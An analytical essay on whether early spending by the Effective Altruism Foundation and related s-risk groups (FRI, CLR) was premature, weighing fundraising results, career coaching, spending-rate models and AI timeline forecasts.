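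EAF made that estimate itself and warned that it might be biased. More than half of the donations came from one campaign, the Double Up Drive in December, in which wealthy poker players matched other people's gifts. EAF credited itself with all the matching money because the players had learned about effective altruism through REG. It counted only about a fifth of what everyone else gave, since many would have donated anyway.

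EAF estimated the extra donations from the tax service by assuming that people give proportionally more when a tax deduction makes giving cheaper. If A is what donors gave and t is their tax rate, the extra donations are A(1 − √(1 − t)). If a German donor with a tax rate of 33% gives €100, about €18 of that is due to the deduction. Across all countries, the extra donations came to $385,609, or 15.5% of the money that passed through the service. EAF thought the model probably underestimated the benefit because it leaves out donors who would have switched to a less effective charity to keep their deduction.

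EAF also estimated that its staff could have earned $250,000 a year elsewhere for each full-time post, or $375,000 in total. Subtracting this still left a net gain of about $5 million. Even if EAF overestimated its influence fivefold, it moved about $1.1 million to other charities that year, more than the two associations and EAF spent on all their own projects in 2014 and 2015 combined.

EAF cut its spending on fundraising by about 41% between 2017 and 2018, yet the donations it credited to itself rose by 21%. It had stopped looking for new donors and concentrated on keeping the important ones. This suggests that the early spending had built relationships with donors who kept giving after EAF cut back. The rise could also have come from a single large campaign, since the Double Up Drive accounted for 63% of the donations EAF credited to REG.

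It is unclear how much of this money helped with s-risks. In 2018, 40% of the money raised went to global health, 23% to animal welfare and 32% to the long-term future. The long-term future's share, about $3.2 million, was more than twice what EAF had expected late that year. In 2017, the poker site PokerStars gave about $230,000 to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's survival. Both groups had broader aims than preventing s-risks.

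The sums were large by FRI's standards. Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov won a team event at the 2017 World Series of Poker and donated half of the $273,964 prize. That gift was more than FRI had spent in 2014 and 2015 combined.

### Careers, staff and donors

By 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was linking its outreach directly to s-risks through career advice. It held more than 80 coaching sessions that year on choosing causes and on careers that might reduce s-risks. It estimated that the resulting changes of plan were worth "at least $400,000 in donations to EAF", or roughly $5,000 a session.

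If that is right, the coaching alone was worth more than EAF's whole community budget of CHF 268,571 for the year. But the figure was preliminary and came from the organization that had given the advice. Its unit is also unusual, since it is the amount of money EAF would have accepted in place of those career changes. A plan to work on s-risks is worth little if the person drops it a year later, and in 2018 nobody could know which people would do that.

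Some people moved from the early programmes into s-risk work. Stefan Torges ran workshops at a seminar for German scholarship students in 2017, became EAF's co-director in 2018 and helped lead its shift to research. Alfredo Parra helped organize the seminar, worked on fundraising for other charities and later joined EAF's board. Max Daniel, who gave the 2017 talk on s-risks, also ran workshops at the seminar.

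Others had been interested in suffering and the far future from the beginning. In June 2017, EAF had an unpaid board of eight, including Daniel, Lukas Gloor, David Althaus, Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann, all of whom worked on s-risks. The conferences and canteen ballots may not have recruited any of them, but the early projects may still have helped by giving such people an office, colleagues and a reason to stay. That benefit is real but almost impossible to measure, and easy to exaggerate.

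Several researchers were also expected to leave FRI in 2018 to continue their work at universities, where some of it had more support. Their salaries appear in the accounts as money spent, but the researchers took what they had learned with them. For example, Oesterheld's theory of safe Pareto improvements grew out of his earlier work at FRI.

The evidence about donors is weaker. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists individual supporters and several institutions, including Macroscopic Ventures and Open Philanthropy, among its funders. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy had given EAF nearly $2.3 million, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* entry. But Open Philanthropy had been ambivalent about EAF's earlier work, so its grants are poor evidence that the canteen ballots impressed donors.

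The Center for Emerging Risk Research, which paid for much of the growth in cooperative AI in 2021, is now called Macroscopic Ventures. In July 2022, when it was called Polaris Ventures, it had assets of around $200 million, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry. The forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry lists grants of around $30 million in 2025 and work on AI conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent people and the welfare of AI systems. These are close to the concerns of CLR and its predecessors.

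Without evidence about how that fund's donors came to care about these subjects, it is safer to give the early programmes no credit for it. The fund began only in 2019, and its donors could share the programmes' interests without having been persuaded by them. If early outreach did help to create even a small part of the fund, the return would be far larger than everything in the accounts for 2014 and 2015.

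### Putting in better numbers

Given these outcomes, we can replace the blanket assumptions about 2015 with a separate guess for each project. The guesses are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values. We assume that half the value of the outreach lasted, through staff and career changes, and that three-quarters of FRI's did. Judged by their own aims, REG kept all its value, because it raised the money it had promised, and Sentience Politics kept half. On these guesses, the lost share is about 36%.

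Someone who cares only about s-risks would keep the same values for outreach and FRI but lower the other two. They might give REG 0.25, for the money that went to AI safety, and Sentience Politics 0.1, for the wider concern about animals and perhaps digital minds. That would raise the lost share to about 62%.

The two people in this example agree on what happened but disagree about whether helping chickens and malaria patients was a proper use of the money. EAF's charter included both aims and many of its donors shared them, so the lower figure is the fairer measure of how well EAF used its donations. The higher figure is a better guide for a donor who gave to prevent s-risks and could have given elsewhere.

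### How large was the loss?

In 2014 and 2015, the groups spent CHF 590,240 on their own projects outside FRI, or roughly $630,000 at the time. This is a small sum, though it can look alarming as a percentage. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Budget* for 2024 has a median plan of £2,263,719, or $2,857,119 in its dollar version, and a more ambitious plan of £2,969,798. Under the median plan, CLR would have spent $630,000 in less than twelve weeks. Its planned office costs for the year, $409,454, were about as large as everything the groups had spent on their own projects in 2015.

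The later years cost more. Adding the other projects' 2016 income and 2018 budget brings the total to about CHF 2.1 million. EAF planned to spend about a million francs in 2017. If two-thirds of that went to projects outside FRI, as in the 2018 budget, the total for the five years is around CHF 2.8 million. This is probably too high, because the projects may not have spent all their 2016 income. So five years of ballots, poker fundraising, conferences and wild-animal research cost at most about as much as CLR planned to spend in 2024.

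Money saved for later would also have bought less work. EAF's 2018 budget allowed CHF 50,000 to CHF 68,000 for each full-time post, including overheads. By 2020, after the move to London, the figure was about $134,000. The posts were not identical, since some of the increase paid for more experienced researchers and a better place to work. But the cost per post had roughly doubled in two years, far faster than savings would normally grow.

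## Does a change of priorities show that the earlier spending was premature?

There is a serious case that the earlier spending was premature. Between 2013 and 2018, the suffering-focused groups paid for ballots, conferences, poker fundraising and essays on suffering subroutines. By 2020, they had dropped most of this work or handed it to others. By 2025, the research on AI conflict that replaced it shared top priority with research on malicious personas. If this pattern continues, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) will replace its current agenda too, perhaps around 2030. If work in a field goes out of date every five or six years, a donor might well prefer to keep the money until somebody understands the problem better.

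Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people inside the groups. In September 2020, seven years after FRI began, Baumann wrote that there were not many "highly urgent interventions" to reduce s-risks directly, and that there might be more later. In a footnote, he added another possible argument for patience, that research into priorities had "(allegedly) failed" to find anything clearly effective. A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described its best ideas as indirect or not robust. At the end of 2025, CLR was still developing tools to judge whether its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements "will actually reduce s-risks or could make things worse".

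Savings would also have been useful late in 2022, when CLR ran short of money. If the groups had saved the CHF 590,240 they spent on their own projects outside FRI in 2014 and 2015, and earned 5% a year on it, they would have had about CHF 850,000 by then. That would have been enough to employ roughly six people for a year at CLR's 2020 costs.

Whether the groups should have waited depends on what would have happened to the ideas and the people in the meantime, and on whether the later work was better.

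### What Baumann meant by investing

Baumann's essay supports the critic less than it first appears to, because he also counted movement building and research into priorities as investments. The early groups did a lot of both. Outreach and FRI together made up 47% of their own-programme spending in 2014 and 52% in 2015. So by Baumann's definition, about half of the money the critic thinks they should have invested was already invested, though with a very uncertain return.

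He also expected fairly modest returns from shares, about 5% a year before inflation for a worldwide portfolio. He calculated that for a moderately cautious investor this was worth the same as a guaranteed 3%, which is not much more than inflation or economic growth. A bolder investor could borrow to double the stake, which in his example raised the expected return to 10.5% and its guaranteed equivalent to 6.1%. So the gain came mainly from a charity's willingness to take risks that other investors avoid. A world war could wipe out the fund, or a government could seize it to pay for the fighting, just when the money might do the most good.

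His main reason for patience was that serious s-risks would probably come later than most threats to humanity's survival, because they seem to require far more advanced technology than a pandemic or a nuclear war does. He thought that direct work usually achieves more in the years just before a danger than long in advance. But he thought investing made little sense for people who expect AI to transform the world soon.

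Baumann also said that perhaps the strongest argument for spending at once was that hardly anyone was funding work on s-risks. The first money in a neglected field tends to do the most good, and the field might never be so neglected again. This argument applies even more strongly to 2014, when FRI had only just begun. Someone who accepts all of Baumann's reasoning could therefore still approve of funding FRI in 2014 while objecting to the canteen ballots.

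### Would the better ideas have come anyway?

Some of these ideas would probably have been developed without the early spending. The theories of war that CLR used came from political science, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something like a surrogate goal. But Yudkowsky expected the idea to fail, and people at FRI developed it. Oesterheld proposed it there in 2016, and his theory of SPIs with Conitzer followed in 2021. The work on renegotiation came in 2024 and the draft policies for AI companies in 2025.

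Each of those steps built on the one before. In his 2014 essay on timing, written for the Global Priorities Project, Ord called this "serial depth". If ten steps have to happen in order, a donor can't catch up by paying for all ten in the last year. He advised putting more effort over the next decade into steering the field and helping it grow. FRI's early research and EAF's career advice would have fitted that recommendation quite well, so by the standards of 2014 they were not obviously too early.

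CLR's newer work on personas is different, because the discovery of emergent misalignment required capable language models. These did not exist in 2014, so more spending then could not have led to an earlier discovery. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since published follow-up work, and one of them might well have found the effect without CLR. The early research deserves little credit for the discovery, except perhaps for keeping together an organization that was ready to take part in it.

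The ideas also cost little, so delaying their funding would have saved little and might have interrupted the work that led to SPIs. Waiting would have saved far more of the money spent on ballots and conferences, but by the standards of a donor who cared only about s-risks, the ballot spending was misdirected rather than premature. Such a donor could have seen before 2020 that vegan canteen menus were only distantly related to reducing s-risks, and could have funded FRI, which already existed, instead.

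### Changes that say little about the old work

A change of plan is evidence about the old work only if some fault in that work helped cause the change. The groups changed their priorities partly because they learned that poker fundraising didn't spread to other industries and came to expect powerful AI sooner. But they also changed because staff left, other effective altruists disliked their moral advocacy, and a large funder made its preferences known.

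A smaller budget for an activity doesn't always mean that an organization has lost faith in it. CLR cut back its community building in 2025 mainly because the staff who did the recruiting had left. Its summer fellowship still drew a record number of applications that year, and CLR hired one of the fellows. It also planned to employ a community coordinator in 2026 to lead the programme again.

It is harder to tell whether CLR was following fashion. By 2025, experiments on language models were common across AI safety, and CLR wanted closer ties with that field. CLR may have been responding sensibly to new opportunities, or it may have moved towards this work because other researchers admired it. If it did leave better work for more fashionable work, the new spending would be the mistake, and the change wouldn't show that the earlier spending was premature.

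### How much better did the later work have to be?

Spending is premature only if a later use of the money would have been better by enough to justify the wait. At 5% a year, a franc saved in 2014 would have grown to about 1.34 francs by 2020. But the cost of a full-time post roughly doubled between 2018 and 2020, after the move to London, so the saved franc would have bought only about two-thirds as much staff time as a franc spent in 2014.

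To break even, an hour of work in 2020 had to do about 1.5 times as much good as an hour in 2014. If there was a 10% chance that the fund would be lost or its trustees would drift from its purpose, the figure rises to nearly 1.7. An improvement of this size was possible, because part of the higher cost paid for more experienced researchers, who alone could have accounted for much of the improvement.

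Nobody knows whether the 2020 agenda met that standard. CLR prioritized AI conflict based on judgement, and no one has shown that the work on bargaining has made an s-risk less likely. That work may have been ten times as valuable as the early essays, or no more valuable than they were.

The critic argues both that the later work was better understood and that it will soon go out of date too, though the second claim weakens the case for having waited. The saved money would have had a good use if the 2020 agenda was a clear improvement, but if that agenda was as doubtful as the work it replaced, there was no better-understood work to save for.

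The critic can reply that donors should have kept their money in the bank through 2020 as well, until the groups settled on an agenda that lasted. Suppose four agendas in five go out of date after about six years. A donor who waits to see one survive that long will wait 30 years on average, so someone who began waiting in 2013 would start spending around 2043. The wait could be even longer, because researchers find the faults in an agenda by working on it, and a fund that employs no researchers would learn about those faults only from others.

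### One circle of people

The changes at EAF, FRI and CLR are not three separate findings, because largely the same people ran all three. As late as December 2021, four of the five trustees listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk had helped to run EAF: Jonas Vollmer, Max Daniel, Stefan Torges and Tobias Baumann. When people share an office, a board and several donors, a change of mind by all of them is little more evidence than a change of mind by one.

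No similar group put its money in shares in 2014 and waited until 2020 to start work on s-risks, so we also have nothing to compare the early spenders with. We can see what they later regretted, but not what donors who waited would have regretted, such as finding in 2020 that nobody had studied the subject.

People in the same circle also produced some of the best-known arguments about when to spend. Those arguments may all be right, but they are hardly independent evidence. Tristan Cook, who co-wrote the main model in favour of faster spending, now runs CLR. CLR paid for some of his co-author Guillaume Corlouer's work on that model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who advised them, had worked at CLR and now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project.

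### How far the odds should move

A small calculation shows how little the change of priorities proves by itself. Imagine 200 new research groups. Half of them spent their early money prematurely, and the other half used it for worthwhile learning. New groups in a new field often change direction, so suppose that 80% of the premature spenders later do so, and 70% of the useful learners. That makes 80 premature groups and 70 useful ones among the 150 that changed. An observer who started with even odds, and then learned that a group had changed its priorities, should now think

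P(premature | change) = 80 / (80 + 70) ≈ 53%.

These percentages are invented, and other people might choose different ones. Someone who thinks that only 30% of useful learners ever change direction would get 73% instead of 53%. But 30% seems too low for groups like FRI, whose first task was to find out what they should work on. With the original percentages, a second change would raise the 53% to 57%, but only if it was unrelated to the first. It would take 17 unrelated changes to get above 90%.

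The example also leaves out misdirected spending, which may be the most likely of the three explanations to lead to a change of plan. Suppose 90% of groups that chose the wrong work later drop it, and that the three explanations start out equally likely. After a change of plan, the probability of misdirected spending is 37.5%, that of useful learning is about 29%, and that of premature spending is still one in three.

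Other kinds of evidence could change the odds much more. For example, the leaders might have written in 2014 that they expected far better opportunities within a few years, then spent the money anyway. If such a document turned up for 30% of premature spenders and 5% of useful learners, finding one would raise the probability of premature spending from 50% to 86%. The early texts provide mixed evidence. Tomasik advised several years of study before large concrete projects, which counts against the campaigns. But he also had a good reason to donate at once, because his employer was matching his gifts.

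Signs that later work used the early work would be evidence against premature spending. If such signs appear for 60% of useful learners but only 20% of premature spenders, finding them would cut the chance of premature spending from 50% to 25%. The development of SPIs from surrogate goals is evidence of this kind, although it concerns only a small part of what the groups spent.

To judge whether the early spending on outreach was premature, it would help to know how the people now working on s-risks first came to the subject. There are so few of them that someone could ask them all in a week. If a third came through a student group in Basel or a coaching session in Berlin, the early outreach would look like a good investment, but if none did, the case for waiting would be much stronger.

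### A model in favour of spending

Economists can also approach the question by working out how fast a funder should spend, regardless of what its past projects achieved. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer built a model to do this for AI safety funders in general. Users can define success as avoiding s-risks caused by AI, but the published figures are not specifically about s-risks.

In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing risks from AI. Each year, the funder buys research, buys influence over AI developers, or invests. Invested money grows by 20% a year at first, the rate at which donations to effective altruism had been growing, and by 8.5% later. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much progress, and doubling the spending on influence only 1.15 times as much. A funder who saves everything to spend at the end would therefore waste much of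 it.

Some purchases also lose their value. Half of any influence disappears in about 2.8 years, for example because other companies overtake the ones the funder knows. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much. Research lasts longer, losing about 3% of its value a year.

Research and influence together determine how well prepared the funder is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest value of

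U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt.

Here p(t) is how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to arrive at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The last factor, where d is 2% a year, accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

The best yearly spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, were roughly these:

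| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

The ranges reflect slightly different figures for the hard cases in different parts of the essay. Cook and Corlouer compared these schedules with spending 4% every year. With AGI expected in 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the better schedule raised the model's measure of success by 39%. With AGI expected in 2050 and a hard problem, the gain was only 1.55%. In the model, the exact spending rate therefore matters little if powerful AI is far away and safety is very difficult.

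When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random within plausible ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. The best plan with one change of rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He and Corlouer estimated that donors concerned with s-risks from AI were spending about 3% a year.

These rates can't be applied directly to GBS Switzerland or EAF, which relied mainly on each year's donations. A charity may spend nearly all its income while its supporters keep most of their wealth invested. Judging the early spending by this model would require knowing how much money all the donors who cared about s-risks had in 2014, which nobody recorded.

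The model also suggests that small funders should be patient. With a tenth of the starting money, the best plan is to save until there is enough to reach the steep part of the curve. The s-risk groups could have been in this position in 2014. But Cook and Corlouer also made a second model, in which a group can build up skills, people and trust, or use them up on direct work that soon loses its value. If AGI is likely around 2040 or 2050, the group should use up no more than about 3% of this capacity a year and keep building the rest. Training researchers and attracting supporters count as building, so the second model supports the early outreach and research more than the first does, provided the new people stayed.

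### Doubts about the figures

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs that the user can change, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". He and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how it treated research that others would do anyway. If there is a lot of this research, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters.

Their estimate of the available money became outdated less than three weeks after they published, when Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt. They had started from $32.3 billion of wealth in effective altruism, of which $17 billion belonged to Bankman-Fried, and assumed that at least $4 billion of the total was for AI safety. Anyone who had followed a spending schedule based on that estimate would have had to cut back sharply, as CLR did. In their model, a funder with less money should generally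 spend a smaller share of it each year.

Philip Trammell, the economist who argues for patient giving, thought the approach was roughly right for someone who controls the whole budget. But with several funders, each one's best choice depends on what the others do, which makes the problem much harder. He also found an error in how the model handles spending in the final months before AGI. Cook accepted that this part was "subtly problematic" and had not computed corrected results. The table above assumes no such spending, so this error doesn't affect it.

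Trammell's own theory leads to a different answer because it assumes that other people are already spending. Trammell (2020) found that a patient donor among less patient ones often does best to invest everything until the fund is large, and that the relative gain from doing so is bigger when the donor's share of the total money is smaller. This makes sense for malaria, where large funders will buy bed nets this year whatever a small donor does. It fits s-risks in 2014 poorly because no large funder was there to pay for the research while FRI saved.

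A simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also leads to lower rates. It assumes that a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety, and that money left after a successful transition to AGI still has value. If AGI has an even chance of arriving by about 2050, spending should peak at around 3% a year. If AGI is expected within a decade, the rate is 5%. If the median arrival date is 100 years away, the best plan is to spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

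That last result is probably the most awkward for FRI. When Tomasik set its early research priorities, his median estimate for human-level AI was about 90 years away. A funder who believed both his forecast and this model would have left the money invested until the 2060s. But the model assumes that money can turn into research instantly and at any scale, which serial depth rules out.

In the discussion below the essay, its author tried applying the model to people's time. If recruiting makes the workforce grow by 20% a year and AGI is likely around 2050, the best plan under the model is to only recruit until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. On those assumptions, EAF's conferences were a better use of time in 2014 than FRI's essays, which is nearly the opposite of what EAF came to think.

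### What counted as early in 2014?

All of these models depend heavily on when powerful AI arrives, and opinions on that changed sharply in late 2026. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

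Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that speedup in November 2026 at under 4%.

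Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait because he doubts that AI can speed up its own development so much without more computing power. He gives about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts concern slightly different milestones but can be roughly compared. For each date, the table shows what a donor would have gained and lost by waiting if that date turned out to be the one that mattered for s-risks.

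| Date of powerful AI | Years after FRI began | Share of that time gone by 2020 | Growth of money saved in 2014, at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 14 | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 2040 (Erdil's median) | 27 | 26% | 3.6 times |
| 2050 (older surveys of experts) | 37 | 19% | 5.8 times |
| About 2104 (Tomasik's early median) | 91 | 8% | 81 times |

If the date is 2027, it's hard to call research in 2014 premature, because a group that waited until 2020 would have lost half of the available time in return for an investment that didn't quite double by the end. Erdil's date still leaves the early researchers only 27 years, and the work on SPIs alone took nine years to get from the first proposal to draft policies. The financial return is large enough to make waiting look clearly attractive only with a date like Tomasik's.

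But this judgement uses hindsight, because FRI's founders did not know in 2014 what forecasters would think in 2026. If they began early while believing that AI was 90 years away, and it arrives in 2027, they were partly lucky. Still, they had reason to allow for being wrong. Someone who saw even a 10% chance of powerful AI before 2030 could sensibly pay for some research immediately, because savings might be nearly worthless if it came that soon. FRI cost $28,422 for the year, a small amount to spend guarding against that possibility.

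Shorter forecasts give much weaker support to the early spending on moral advocacy. If AI that outdoes every expert arrives in 2028, the few attitudes changed by a 2016 ballot will have had little time to spread. Saving the money for a ballot in 2024 would not have made it more useful, so to someone concerned only with s-risks, a short timeline makes this spending look misdirected rather than premature. Erdil's later date makes the spending easier to defend, because people who joined a student group in 2014 could be in senior positions by 2040.

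The disagreement also affects what donors should do now. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares two forecasts much like these, with medians of 2027 and 2039. In Cook's model, funders who were almost certain of the later date did 35–40% better, judged by their new beliefs, when they switched their beliefs and spending to the earlier one. Funders who made the opposite switch did about 20% better. The potential losses were largest if safety was hard and funders spent too quickly because they were wrongly confident that AI was close. Changing confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points made little or no difference.

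That last finding is useful because the forecasts keep changing. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that an AGI company would value more than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that their forecasts "haven't changed much", and the large revision came in November. CLR's target is 12 months of reserves, which would last until about the end of 2027. That is ordinary prudence if Erdil is right, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, AI may by then already be doing the research that CLR is saving to pay for.
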